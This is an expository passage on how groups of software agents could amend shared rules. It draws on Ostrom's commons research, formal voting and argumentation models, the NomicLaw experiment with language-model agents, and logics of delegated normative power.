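Artikis's agents could vote on their rules only because a designer had given them that right. The best evidence that such a right helps a group comes from people who share common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. Keeping others away from these resources is hard, and what one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. Elinor Ostrom, who mapped the levels of rules mentioned earlier, won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for showing that users can often manage such resources without a government or a private owner.

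### Ostrom's levels of rules

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, sorts rules into three levels. Operational rules govern daily use, such as who may open an irrigation gate on which day, who checks, and what the penalty is for stealing water. Collective-choice rules determine how people make the operational rules, for example by a vote at a spring meeting. Constitutional-choice rules determine who may take part in collective choice and how people make the collective-choice rules, including whether the farmers' council should have five members or nine.

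On the server, the order of the queue is an operational rule, and "four votes change the queue" is a collective-choice rule. A rule about who may change the number of votes required is a constitutional rule. These three kinds of rule correspond to levels 0, 1 and 2 in Artikis's example.

Ostrom observed that people change the rules at one level while treating the rules at a deeper level as fixed. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which helps people know what to expect from each other. The levels need not be formal. For example, farmers may settle next season's rota in a coffeehouse. People with no authority over any deeper level are "stuck in a single-tier world" and can only do their best under rules made by others. The cars at Bou and colleagues' road junction were in this position.

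### What happens when users take part

Ostrom compared institutions that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to satisfy. The third is that most people affected by the operational rules can take part in changing them. Voting is one way to do this, but the principle doesn't require it.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 77 cases coded from 91 later studies. For 49 cases, the studies had enough information to tell both whether users took part in changing the rules and whether management succeeded.

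| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Users could take part | 20 | 7 |
| Users could not take part | 6 | 16 |

Of the groups with participation, 74 per cent succeeded, compared with 27 per cent of the others. If participation and success were unrelated, a link this strong would appear in about one in a thousand samples.

The usual explanation is that users know things officials don't. The municipality of Dhulikhel, Nepal, banned all harvesting in a forest where villagers had customarily gathered leaf litter for animal bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. Few people complied, monitoring was weak, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

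The figures still don't prove that participation causes success. Success may instead make participation easier, since a healthy fishery may leave its users with the time and goodwill to hold meetings. Cox and colleagues report a similar problem with forest guards in India, where villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. People can also have a formal right to participate without having real influence. All residents of Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, belonged to the assembly that made decisions about grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective and management failed. Critics of the principle mostly worry about such cases, in which powerful locals or outside officials make the real decisions.

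### Ostrom's principles as logic

In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, wrote six of the eight principles in the Event Calculus:

1. Clear boundaries separate members from outsiders.
2. The rules for sharing the resource fit local conditions.
3. Those affected by the operational rules take part in choosing them.
4. Monitors who answer to the members, or are members themselves, watch the resource and its users.
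5. Penalties start low and rise with repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

The seventh principle is that outside authorities don't challenge the group's right to make its own rules. Pitt and colleagues satisfied it by leaving such authorities out of the model. They left the eighth, which concerns institutions nested inside larger ones, for later work.

The third principle needs a rule about who has the power to vote. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

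```
pow(Ag, vote(Ag, X, M)) holdsAt T  ←
    status(M) = open     holdsAt T  ∧
    role(Ag) = member    holdsAt T  ∧
    voted(M) = List      holdsAt T  ∧  Ag ∉ List
```

Agent Ag has the power to cast vote X on issue M if the ballot on M is open, Ag is a member, and Ag has not already voted. The rule has no condition on sanctions, so a member that takes more than its share temporarily loses the power to request resources but, unlike a sanctioned agent in Artikis's example, can still vote.

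One member, the head, opens and closes the ballot. Once it is closed, another rule puts the head under a duty to declare the result that follows from the votes and the current counting method:

```
obl(C, declare(C, W, M)) holdsAt T  ←
    role(C) = head         holdsAt T  ∧
    status(M) = closed     holdsAt T  ∧
    votes(M) = Q           holdsAt T  ∧
    method(M) = Count      holdsAt T  ∧
    winner(Count, Q, W)
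```

As in Artikis's protocol, the rule changes when a head with the power to declare the result does so. The members can vote on the counting method in the same way.

Pitt and colleagues don't specify when the head has the power to declare a result, so a designer would have to decide whether a false declaration is void or valid but punishable. If it is void, the members need to check the count. They can do this without learning how anyone voted, because the model keeps a list of votes and a separate, sorted list of voters.

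### A simulation of lasting institutions

Pitt and colleagues then tested the principles in a simulation, with 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool that held at most 10,000 units. The pool refilled at every step, at a rate that changed every 50 steps. An institution ended when its pool was empty, when no members remained, or after 500 steps. Each member requested about 50 units at a time. Under the queue rule, members at the front received their full requests until the supply ran out. Under rationing, nobody received more than an equal share. With the third principle switched on, the members voted on these two rules at every step, and the one with the most votes won. Without it, an outside party chose the rule every 50 steps.

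Pitt and colleagues ran each combination 100 times. In the first setting, every member obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders stole from the pool. In the second, half the members also overdrew, by up to 20 per cent, and some took the wrong amount by accident.

| Setting | Principles switched on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient members | 1 | All pools empty after about 140 steps |
| Obedient members | 1 and 2 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long |
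| Obedient members | 1 to 3 | All lasted to the end |
| Half the members overdraw | 1 to 3 | Four-fifths empty before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 |
| Half the members overdraw | 1 to 4 | Very few empty, but far more than 50 members expelled |
| Half the members overdraw | 1 to 5 | None empty |
| Half the members overdraw | 1 to 6 | Very few empty, and more members stayed |

In the first setting, the third principle also raised the agents' total withdrawals from the pool, from about 780,000 units to 1,993,000, close to the theoretical maximum of 2,002,000.

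The members' vote made a large difference, but this may be because they voted 50 times as often as the outside party chose. The outside party used the same process to choose between the rules, and might have done as well if it had decided at every step. The members also had no local knowledge that the outside party lacked, so the simulation doesn't test the main explanation for Ostrom's principle. It does show that a vote alone isn't enough when members cheat.

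Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. This is too strong for voting. They never tested monitoring, penalties and appeals together without voting, so nobody knows whether an institution with cheating members would have survived without it.

### What a voting procedure has to settle

Deciding that members may vote leaves several choices open, and each can change the outcome.

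Pitt and colleagues give every member one vote, so whoever controls membership can influence the result. In their model, a gatekeeper admits and expels members. If the rules leave expulsion to the gatekeeper's judgement, it has the power to expel any member, but has permission to do so only if that member has collected enough sanctions. A gatekeeper could therefore break the rules by expelling three opponents just before a ballot, and they would still lose their votes. The model also allows members to decide expulsions by vote instead, which prevents this.

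Somebody must also decide which options go on the ballot. Suppose seven agents share the server, where an agent may take nine turns in a row. Four want a lower limit and three want to keep nine. If the ballot offers limits of three, four and nine, the four reformers may split evenly between three and four. Nine then wins with three votes, though a majority opposes it. A defender of the old rule could cause this by proposing an extra option. Comparing the options in pairs prevents it, since three and four would each beat nine by four votes to three. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) describes a widely used method of this type and proves that adding near-copies of an option doesn't distort the result. The software project Debian adopted the method in 2003.

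A quorum, the minimum number of voters for a valid ballot, prevents a few agents from changing the rules while the rest are offline. Pitt and colleagues' voting rules have none, so a head could open a ballot and close it after a single vote. But a quorum also lets opponents block a change by not voting. Suppose a group of six agents has a quorum of four, and three agents favour a change, one opposes it and two do not vote. The change passes by three to one if the opponent votes, but fails for lack of a quorum if the opponent abstains.

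The number of votes needed to pass a change depends on whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of the whole membership. When Artikis's agents adopted random choice, three of the five votes cast were in favour. There were six members, so the motion would have failed if it had needed a majority of all members.

Finally, the procedure must determine what happens if no proposal passes. Usually the old rule stays, so a rule that few members would choose today can survive because its opponents can't agree on a replacement. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation the old rule had no such advantage, because the members chose again at each step. A rule can also expire on a set date unless the group renews it, so its supporters need enough votes to keep it.

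### How majorities can go round in a circle

Suppose three agents share a server, and each wants as many hours a day on it as possible. They are choosing between three rule sets:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set X | 12 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Rule set Y | 4 hours | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Rule set Z | 8 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |

X is in force, and a simple majority can change it. Agent 2 proposes Y, which gives agents 2 and 3 four more hours each and takes eight from agent 1, so it passes by two votes to one. Agent 3 then proposes Z, which passes with the votes of agents 1 and 3. Agent 1 then proposes X, which passes with the votes of agents 1 and 2. After three amendments, X is back in force, and agent 2 can propose Y again.

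Each agent's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, with Y preferred to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. *Engaging Impossibilities and Possibilities* (Ostrom, 2007) summarizes the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no procedure short of dictatorship can always produce consistent group choices while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Schulze's method can pick a winner from many cycles, but this one ends in a tie because the three majorities are equally large.

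The agents could limit themselves to two votes, one between two of the rule sets and another between the winner and the third. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, the rule set that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome. For example, if X faces Y first, Y wins and then loses to Z. If Y faces Z first, Z wins and then loses to X.

A threshold above two thirds stops the cycle, because every change in the example has the support of exactly two of the three agents. A threshold of exactly two thirds would let all the changes pass.

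The same threshold works for any number of voters, as long as they all vote and rank the three rule sets without ties. No voter with a consistent ranking can favour all three steps of a cycle, because that would mean preferring Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Each voter therefore opposes at least one step. With 90 voters, there are at least 90 objections spread over three steps, so at least one step has 30 or more opponents and at most 60 supporters. That step fails if a change needs more than two thirds of the votes. The group may still make one or two of the changes, but it can't complete the cycle.

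By the same reasoning, ruling out a cycle of four rule sets requires a threshold above three quarters, and ruling out a cycle of k rule sets requires one above (k − 1)/k. In Artikis's example, 75 per cent means five votes when all six members take part. The members could therefore still vote through a cycle of six rule sets in which each change hurt a different member, and only a unanimity requirement would prevent it.

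### The price of a high threshold

A high threshold also protects bad rules. Suppose the three agents begin with a rule set that gives agent 1 twenty hours and the others two each. Agents 2 and 3 propose eight hours for each of the three. A simple majority would adopt this, but if a change needs more than two thirds, agent 1 can block it forever or demand something in return for its vote.

Delaying a rule change can be just as harmful. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, the members switched from the queue to rationing when the pool ran low. If the switch had required more than two thirds of 100 votes, 34 members who still thought the pool was plentiful could have blocked it while the pool drained.

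Yet if the agents begin with eight hours each, the same threshold prevents two of them from taking twelve hours each and leaving the third with nothing. Whether a veto is good depends on the rule it preserves, so a high threshold makes the choice of the first rules much more important. Ostrom's levels suggest a compromise in which a simple majority can change operational rules, but changes at deeper levels need more votes. The agents could then change the server's queue quickly, while a guaranteed minimum of hours for every agent would be harder to remove.

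### From villages to software

Some of the case for participation also applies to software agents, which, like villagers, may have local knowledge that the authorities lack. Software can also vote at every step, which no village assembly could do. Getting someone to organize a vote may be easier too. Ostrom discusses the worry that each person may leave this work to others, because a new rule benefits everybody, even those who did nothing to bring it about. A designer can program agents to make proposals when the current rule is failing, as Artikis did.

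The resources that artificial agents share may differ from common-pool resources such as forests. Keeping villagers out of a forest is difficult, but an operator can shut an agent out of a server by cancelling its password. The comparison fits better for a network of sensors that relay each other's messages, because it has no central controller.

Ostrom's principles also depend on people who care how others are treated. Pitt and Diaconescu, in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, warn designers not to assume that agents will choose fair rules merely because they take part in choosing them, since the agents have no concept of fairness. They describe a later simulation that partly remedied this by ranking the agents requesting resources by several standards of fairness, such as need and effort, and combining the rankings in a weighted vote. The designers supplied the standards,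 and the agents decided only how much weight each one had. The allocation at any one moment could be very unequal, but over time it was fairer than strict queuing, rationing or random choice.

Copying is a more serious problem, because a company can start many copies of its agent in seconds, whereas farmers can't copy themselves before a meeting. Suppose six companies each have one agent on the server, and each agent has one vote. With five extra copies, one company controls a simple majority, six votes out of eleven. If changes need more than two thirds, it must control eleven votes out of sixteen, which takes only five more copies. The higher threshold also makes blocking easier, because a company with two extra copies has three votes out of eight, enough to veto any change.

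The obvious defence is to give each company one vote, however many agents it runs. Somebody then has to verify which company is behind each agent, and a company might still register under several names. One vote per company also changes who takes part, since the agents now vote on behalf of their owners.

Separate companies may also use agents from the same developer. Suppose three agents each misjudge a proposed rule one time in five. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent. Requiring a larger majority does not help, because agents that make the same mistake will approve a bad rule unanimously.

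One software update may let the developer of the voting agents change how they all vote. The developer would then control the rules without holding any institutional power. A vote among its agents would differ little from a rule change imposed from above, except that the voting record would not show who had made the decision.

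## The view that rule changes should be settled by argument

On the third view of who should change the rules, an amendment becomes binding only if its proponents can answer the objections to it. One reason to settle rule changes by argument is that a company that starts five extra copies of its agent gets five extra votes, but if all the copies post the same objection, they have made only one objection. Another is that a vote counts how many agents want a change, whatever their reasons. Four of the six agents on the server might vote for "shortest job first" because their own jobs are short that day, even after a fifth has pointed out that a long job could wait forever.

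### Arguments and attacks

The standard formal tool is the argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. As Doutre and Mailly explain in *Constraints and changes*, an argumentation system also needs a semantics, a method for working out from the attacks which arguments to accept. A cautious one, called the grounded semantics, applies two rules until nothing changes:

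1. An argument stands if all the arguments that attack it have fallen, or if none attack it.
2. An argument falls if an argument that stands attacks it.

Suppose the six agents are debating the queue rule and have produced four arguments:

- A: The group should adopt "shortest job first", because it reduces the average wait.
- B: Agents will understate the length of their jobs, so the new order won't work. (B attacks A.)
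- C: The scheduler records how long each job really takes, so it can penalize agents that understate. (C attacks B.)
- D: If short jobs keep arriving, a long job may never run. (D attacks A.)

Nothing attacks C or D, so both stand. B falls because C attacks it, and A falls because D attacks it. The amendment fails because its proponents have answered only one of the two objections.

They can still change the proposal. Let A′ be "shortest job first, except that any job that has waited two hours goes next". D does not attack A′, because no long job can be passed over forever. B still attacks A′, but C defeats B, so A′ stands. A ballot on the first proposal would have produced only a yes or a no, but the dispute showed what had to change.

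The result depends on which arguments the agents have thought of so far. Suppose someone adds argument E, that the operator is about to stop recording running times. E attacks C, so C falls, B stands and A′ falls. A group that settles amendments this way needs a closing date and a rule for good objections that arrive late. The simplest rule is to keep the amendment in force and treat the objection as grounds for a new amendment.

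Some disputes have no clear result. One agent may argue that order of arrival is fairer, another that "shortest job first" is fairer, and each argument attacks the other. The grounded semantics accepts neither. Other semantics recognise two reasonable positions, one for each argument. An amendment that rests on one of these arguments fails if it must hold in every position, but passes if it need hold in only one. The choice of semantics therefore affects how easy the rules are to change, much as the size of the required majority does in a vote. Doutre and Mailly note that an agent may want others to consider a new attack or accept a particular argument, or may even want to relax the semantics.

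Arguments about norms have distinct parts that objectors can challenge. Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre build them from a brute fact, an institutional fact and a conclusion about what someone must or may do. For example, a job ran for eleven minutes, which counts as an overrun, so its owner owes a penalty. One objector might say that loading time doesn't count as running time. Another might agree that the job overran but argue that hospitals should be exempt from the penalty. If the first is right, the group should amend a definition, and if the second is right, it should amend the norm.

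### Disputes as games

A dialogue game determines who may speak, when they may speak and when the dispute ends, all of which an argumentation framework leaves open. Henry Prakken, who works on formal models of legal argument, divides such a game into a protocol that specifies the allowed moves at each point, rules for how each utterance affects the participants' commitments, and rules that define the outcome. A commitment here is a statement that a participant has publicly taken on and must defend or withdraw.

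The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described such a game in 1977. A proponent claims a thesis, an opponent questions it, and a determiner decides whether the proponent has defended it successfully. The opponent may reply that, for all the proponent has shown, the thesis could be false, without having to prove that it is. Gerhard Brewka later expressed Rescher's theory in formal logic. *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, 2006) turns Brewka's version into a program and adds deadlines.

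In the program, each side either holds a statement, does not hold it, or has it as "unconfirmed", which means that the other side has claimed it and is waiting for an answer. The moves are:

| Move | Proper if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The speaker does not hold the statement and has no claim of it to answer | The speaker holds it, and it becomes unconfirmed for the other side unless that side already holds it |
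| Concede | The statement is unconfirmed for the speaker | The speaker holds it |
| Deny | The statement is unconfirmed for the speaker | The speaker does not hold it |
| Retract | The speaker holds the statement | The speaker no longer holds it, and the other side no longer has to answer it |
| Declare a winner | That side is winning or the dispute is unresolved, and that side is not already the declared winner | That side is the winner |

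A move must also be timely. The proponent starts by claiming the thesis, the two sides then take turns, and the determiner can declare a winner only when time runs out. In a 2003 version, Artikis and colleagues counted a move as valid only if the agent had the institutional power to make it. The 2006 version replaces power with the more detailed conditions of being proper and timely.

The proponent is winning if both sides accept the thesis, and the opponent is winning if the proponent no longer accepts it. Each side accepts whatever follows from the statements it holds, so an opponent can lose without conceding the thesis itself. For example, the opponent might concede that the group should use whichever queue order gives the shortest average wait, and later concede that "shortest job first" does so.

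Artikis and colleagues include an optional principle from Rescher that silence implies consent, so a side that has not answered a claim counts as accepting it. This prevents opponents from blocking a change by saying nothing, but it is risky when messages get lost. The agent that never received the noon message about the queue would be treated as having consented to the new order.

Moves made out of turn take effect unless another participant objects immediately. Brewka introduced this rule, and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings, has a similar one. This feature lets participants overlook harmless irregularities, but a participant that keeps speaking out of turn forces the others to object every time. Artikis and colleagues therefore limit how many such moves an agent may make. An agent that exceeds the limit gets a sanction. If the dispute then ends unresolved, an opponent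 without a sanction can block a declaration in the sanctioned agent's favour.

The C+ program has an important limitation for amendments because it needs a complete list of the statements anyone may claim, so nobody can raise an objection the designer did not foresee. Artikis and colleagues also built an Event Calculus version that does not need the list, though it is less suited to planning.

### Debating the rules of debate

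In Brewka's dynamic argument systems (2001), the model for Artikis's levels, participants can debate a rule of their current debate one level up. For example, an agent arguing about the queue might complain that ten seconds is too short a time to answer a claim. If the complaint succeeds, the original debate continues under the new time limit.

Gerard Vreeswijk, a Dutch researcher on formal argument, allowed parts of the definition of a dispute to change within a single logical system. A participant can put forward a partial protocol specification, meaning one or more rules of debate, such as "each side has a minute to reply". The participants argue about it like any other claim, and if its proponent establishes it, it becomes an effective point of order and governs the debate from then on. Vreeswijk showed that some of these specifications undermine themselves. One can imagine a participant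 proposing that nobody may change the rules of debate by debating them, a rule that would forbid the process used to adopt it.

The computer scientist Jarred McGinnis let agents change a protocol in the middle of a conversation. His doctoral thesis, *On the Mutability of Protocols*, builds on the Lightweight Coordination Calculus, a language for protocols that agents carry out by passing messages, with no central controller. McGinnis and Robertson explain in *Dynamic and Distributed Interaction Protocols* that an agent can adapt the protocol and send the new version to its partners. In *Flexible Protocols as an Implementation of Dialogue Games*, McGinnis (2003) hoped that putting the dialogue game into the protocol would let designers make fewer assumptions about each agent.

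Agents that rewrite a conversation need some guide to which changes make sense. In the thesis, FIPA ACL, a standard message language for software agents, proved unsuitable as a guide, and dialogue games were more productive. This is probably because FIPA ACL was designed for general use and doesn't specify enough about how one message should answer another. FIPA ACL also lacks moves for argument. *Protocols of Peter McBurney* describes Fatio, a protocol that adds moves such as challenging and justifying a statement to FIPA ACL's 22 message types. If an agent may only accept or reject a proposed queue rule, a dialogue game suggests also letting it ask for a reason, which the proposer must then give.

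McGinnis's method lets a single agent add a new branch to the conversation without anyone else ratifying it. That is reasonable for adding a question, but less so for adding a branch in which silence counts as consent. The changes also made it hard to reconstruct how a protocol had come about, so the thesis presents another method that keeps a full account of each step. A group would need such a record to check whether an amendment was valid.

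### Who judges the dispute?

If the proponent still accepts the amendment when time runs out and the opponent still does not, the dispute is unresolved. Most serious disagreements about rules would probably end this way. In the version by Artikis and colleagues, the determiner may then declare either side the winner. Rescher's determiner was supposed to consider how plausible the proponent's unconceded claims were, but the program has no such test.

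Artikis and colleagues call a result fair if the winning side is declared the winner or if the dispute is unresolved. They prove that the result is fair if and only if the determiner has no unfulfilled duty at the end. By their definition, a determiner that always favoured its own company's agent in unresolved disputes would produce fair results. The determiner can also misbehave when one side has clearly won. An objection can cancel a wrong declaration, but it cannot produce the right one, and it is useless if the determiner declares nothing. The remedies they suggest, such as barring the determiner from future disputes, come afterwards.

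If the opponent won every unresolved dispute, the group would not need a determiner. But any agent could then veto an amendment by refusing to concede, so amendments would in effect require unanimity. If the proponent won instead, agents would be rewarded for refusing to back down from bad proposals.

Computing the result from an argumentation framework is less neutral than it looks, because somebody has to decide which attacks to include, and whoever does so is a judge. The six agents might disagree about whether penalties deter agents from understating their jobs. If penalties don't deter them, C fails as an objection to B, and A′ is defeated. The calculation cannot settle that disagreement because it starts from the assumption that C attacks B.

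An agent that judges arguments over rule changes could at least be required to give reasons. Prakken's *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* reconstructs a Dutch civil case as a dialogue in which the judge makes argumentative moves alongside the two adversaries. If the judging agent had to do the same, other agents could examine its reasons and, if the rules allowed appeals, contest them.

The members could also settle the dispute by voting after the debate, as in Artikis's transition protocol. This brings back the problems of voting, including extra votes from copies of agents, and voters can ignore the arguments. In Artikis's run, agent 2 voted to adopt a simple majority rule after a debate about it, though the change soon hurt that agent. The debate may still help if it brings out facts that voters didn't know.

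### What stops endless debates about the debate?

An agent that likes the current queue rule can delay an amendment by questioning the rules of debate, then the rules for debating those rules, and so on. *Metadialogues* (2002) describes something similar among people, at an international whaling conference that got stuck on whether Iceland could join the discussion. The delegates then started shouting about how to decide that question, and the chair refused to hold a vote.

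*Metadialogues* proposes rules that allow such challenges but make them costly. Either party may claim that the other's move broke the rules, and must then defend that claim in a side debate. Both parties remain bound by what they have already agreed about how to argue. If the challenger wins, the other party must withdraw the move and may replace it with another. If the challenger loses, the move stands and the original debate resumes. The loser pays the costs of the side debate. The same rules apply to challenges within a side debate.

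A party about to lose can still escape by opening another debate one level up before the loss becomes apparent. *Metadialogues* offers no solution except to stop talking to such a person. It mentions that a top level where nobody can challenge a move might work for machines, though it would seem dogmatic in debates between people. Artikis's protocol has such a top level, where the designer has fixed the voting rule. Software can also easily penalize lost debates, for instance by deducting computing time, but a flat penalty would deter a small company's agent more than a large company's.

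Deadlines are another solution. In the version by Artikis and colleagues, each side has a fixed number of turns and a limited number of moves per turn. But a deadline ends the debate without settling it, so a party that is losing can hold out until the determiner has to decide. Stricter limits on debate therefore leave more to the determiner's judgment.

Participants may also stop arguing and start bargaining. *Metadialogues* recounts a scene from Plato's *Protagoras* in which Socrates complains that his opponent's speeches are too long and threatens to leave. After several proposals, they agree to take turns asking and answering questions, with the audience as umpire. Some participants gave reasons, but the threat also had an effect. An agent whose departure would badly hurt the others could get its way by threatening to leave, however good or bad its arguments were.

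### Do better arguers win over better rules?

This view depends on the side with the better rule winning more often than the side that argues better. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had language models make rules for four imaginary legal problems about AI, including a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent got ten points if its proposal won and five if it tied. Some models won much more often than others. The winning rules were never applied, whereas in later experiments the rules that agents enact take effect.

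In the mixed groups, ten agents ran on ten different open-source models. There were six runs for each problem, which made 120 rounds, and 90 of them produced a winner. With equal chances, each model would have won about nine rounds. The actual numbers were:

| Model | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 |
| Llama2 | 16 |
| Phi4-Reasoning | 13 |
| Granite3.3 | 12 |
| Phi4-Mini-Reasoning | 12 |
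| Phi4 | 8 |
| Gemma2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 | 2 |
| Gemma3 | 1 |
| Llama3 | 1 |

Differences this large would almost never arise by chance, and the choice of legal problem had no significant effect. These models are all far behind current ones, so the ranking matters less than the gap between the top and the bottom. If companies used models this unequal to debate their shared rules, a few companies would write most of the rules.

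Hota and Jokinen describe the frequent winners as more persuasive, but they did not check whether the winning rules were better. They say that a high win rate does not show that a rule is legally sound. Llama2 won sixteen times as often as its successor, Llama3, which is hard to explain by ability alone. Votes may also have depended on things other than the arguments. Agents could see all earlier votes and scores, and in the mixed groups they returned a vote from the previous round 16 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random voting among ten proposals.

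Hota and Jokinen also ran groups of five copies of the same model. Agents voted for themselves more often in these groups, with the rate reaching 87 per cent for Llama2, compared with 3 to 44 per cent across the models in mixed groups. They conclude that identical groups give weaker models a better chance, since Gemma3's win rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. But when all five agents run on Gemma3, every winner is a Gemma3 agent. The average win rate then depends only on how many rounds had a winner, not on how well Gemma3 argues, and it can't exceed 20 per cent.

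The experiment also only partly tests settling amendments by argument, because it had no separate stage for objections and replies. A model could win votes with a well-written justification that would have failed under questioning. Objections might narrow the gap between stronger and weaker models, since finding one flaw in a rule can be easier than writing a good rule, or widen it, since weaker models would miss more objections and an argument stands if nobody finds the objection to it in time.

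One advantage of voting is that an agent can oppose a rule that makes it worse off even if it can't explain what is wrong with the argument for it. In a dispute, it would have to turn its interest into an argument, such as "my jobs would wait twice as long". Even then, a basic argumentation framework has no way to count how many agents are worse off, or by how much. One agent's small delay and five agents' long delays would each be a single argument that the proponents must answer.

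Giving each side the same number of turns, as Artikis and colleagues do, stops one side from overwhelming the other with arguments, but it doesn't make them equally skilled at arguing. Weaker agents could get help from stronger models, as people in court hire lawyers, but the rules would still depend partly on who could get the best advocate.

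## The view that authority over rules should be delegated and revocable

A debate about a rule can last longer than the problem that prompted it. Suppose the server's operator expands to forty sites, each with its own queue, and one night, while the operator is asleep, a power cut disables half the machines at one site. Agents at the other sites have little reason to debate or vote on the rule for a queue they never use. If one agent at the affected site already had the authority to change the local queue rule, it could shorten the time limit on jobs immediately and lengthen it again when the electricity came back.

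The main argument for delegating authority over rules is that a single legislature doesn't know the conditions at every site and hears about new problems late. On this view, it should give officers the power to make rules, limit how each may use it, and take it back from those who use it badly. The power could come from the operator or from the agents, who might elect the officer. Either way, the officer's rules bind everybody as soon as it issues them, without a vote or a debate. The other agents' only protections are the limits on the officer's power and the threat that the officer will lose it.

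### A goal, a power, or both

Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish delegating a task from delegating a power. In their example, a city admits only "ecological" cars on smoggy days, and cars with catalytic converters are supposed to qualify. A car with a converter does not count as ecological until an office stamps it, so an officer's act comes between the brute fact (the converter) and the institutional one (ecological status). One would expect a simple constitutive rule, under which the converter alone makes a car ecological.

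The city could have handed over only a goal, for instance by asking a garage to find out which cars have converters. The garage would have a job to do, but its findings would not change any car's status. Or the city could have granted only an institutional power. When a driver sells her car, her signature makes the buyer its owner, but the city doesn't mind whether she sells. Delegation of power joins the two. The stamp counts as making the car ecological, and the city also has the goal that the office stamp cars with converters. (Boella and van der Torre can give a city goals because they treat a normative system as an agent.)

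An officer can therefore use the power against the goal. If he stamps a friend's old car that has no converter, he abuses the power, but the car still becomes ecological and may enter the centre. The office can also leave the power unused. If it closes for August, a car with a working converter may not enter. Neither fault could occur under the simple constitutive rule, which needs no officer.

Delegated power over rules can also be misused or left unused. Suppose the operator lets an officer shorten the time limit when a site is crowded. The officer might shorten it on a quiet day to cut off a rival's long job, or do nothing while jobs pile up. The operator could make the officer's announcement void unless the site is crowded, but then each agent would have to check for itself, and the officer was there partly to save them that work. Inaction is easier to deal with, because the limit can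 shorten automatically if the wait reaches three hours and the officer has not acted.

### What a higher authority can protect

A higher authority can limit a lower one through both commands and permissions. So far "permission" has meant only that nothing prohibits an act, which von Wright called weak permission. He called a permission strong when a norm expressly allows the act. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, explain why strong permission matters when there is more than one authority.

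In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a master gives orders to a slave. Whatever the master has not forbidden is permitted, so the master needs to issue permissions only to lift earlier bans. In 1986 Bulygin added a third player, a Minister appointed by King Rex. The Minister's commands bind the subjects as if Rex had given them, but the Minister cannot alter Rex's own commands and permissions. If Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and the Minister then bans hunting all week, the ban has no effect on Saturdays.

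Nobody had forbidden hunting when Rex permitted it, so the permission changed nothing at the time. It mattered later because it prevented the Minister from banning hunting on Saturdays. In their model of hierarchies, which Hansen and van der Torre describe, Boella and van der Torre define two kinds of redundancy. A norm is weakly redundant if removing it would leave everybody's present obligations the same, and strongly redundant if removing it would make no difference regardless of what norms the authorities added later. Rex's permission was weakly but not strongly redundant when he issued it. In Hohfeld's terms, it gave hunters an immunity against the Minister.

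The model uses input/output logic. Ordinary logic is awkward for norms because its valid arguments preserve truth, and norms are neither true nor false. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, therefore treat a set of norms as a device that takes in facts and puts out obligations. A norm is a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is required". If a is among the facts, the device puts out x. When the outputs would contradict each other or the facts, the logic keeps as many norms as it can without a contradiction, and there may be several ways to do this.

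Boella and van der Torre added permissions to the norms that compete for a place in this set, and ranked the norms by the authority that issued them. Bulygin's story then has two norms:

- R, a permission from Rex: (Saturday, hunting)
- M, an obligation from the Minister: (always, no hunting)

On a Saturday, the logic works as follows:

1. If both norms stay, the output includes "hunting" and "no hunting", so one has to go.
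2. Dropping either one removes the contradiction, which leaves two candidates, {R} and {M}.
3. Rex ranks above the Minister, so the logic prefers {R}. Without M there is no obligation to refrain, and people may hunt.

On a Tuesday, R's condition is false, so R produces no output. Both norms can stay, and the Minister's ban applies. The same procedure protects a higher authority's command. If Rex orders everybody to pay a tax and the Minister permits farmers not to, the logic drops the Minister's permission.

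The ranking is essential because lawyers also have a principle that a later norm displaces an earlier one, and under that principle alone the Minister's ban would prevail. The logic must also include permissions when it decides which norms prevail. An earlier version ignored them when it chose which obligations to keep, so a code that forbade killing but permitted it in self-defence still forbade killing in self-defence.

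*A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) resolves such conflicts by giving explicit permissions priority over obligations. This makes sense if one legislator wrote the whole code, since a legislator who expressly permits something means to allow it. In a hierarchy, however, giving permissions priority regardless of rank would let the Minister cancel Rex's tax. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) returned to permission in input/output logic but left hierarchies of norms to further research.

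A strong permission protects less than it seems to, because another rule can undermine it without contradicting it. Suppose the Minister leaves the permission to hunt on Saturday in place but bans carrying guns. The two norms do not contradict each other, so both stand, and Saturday's hunters go out unarmed. The conflict appears in the logic only if the facts include that hunting requires a gun. Similarly, if the server's operator permits every agent to run jobs overnight, an officer might still put one agent last in every night's queue.

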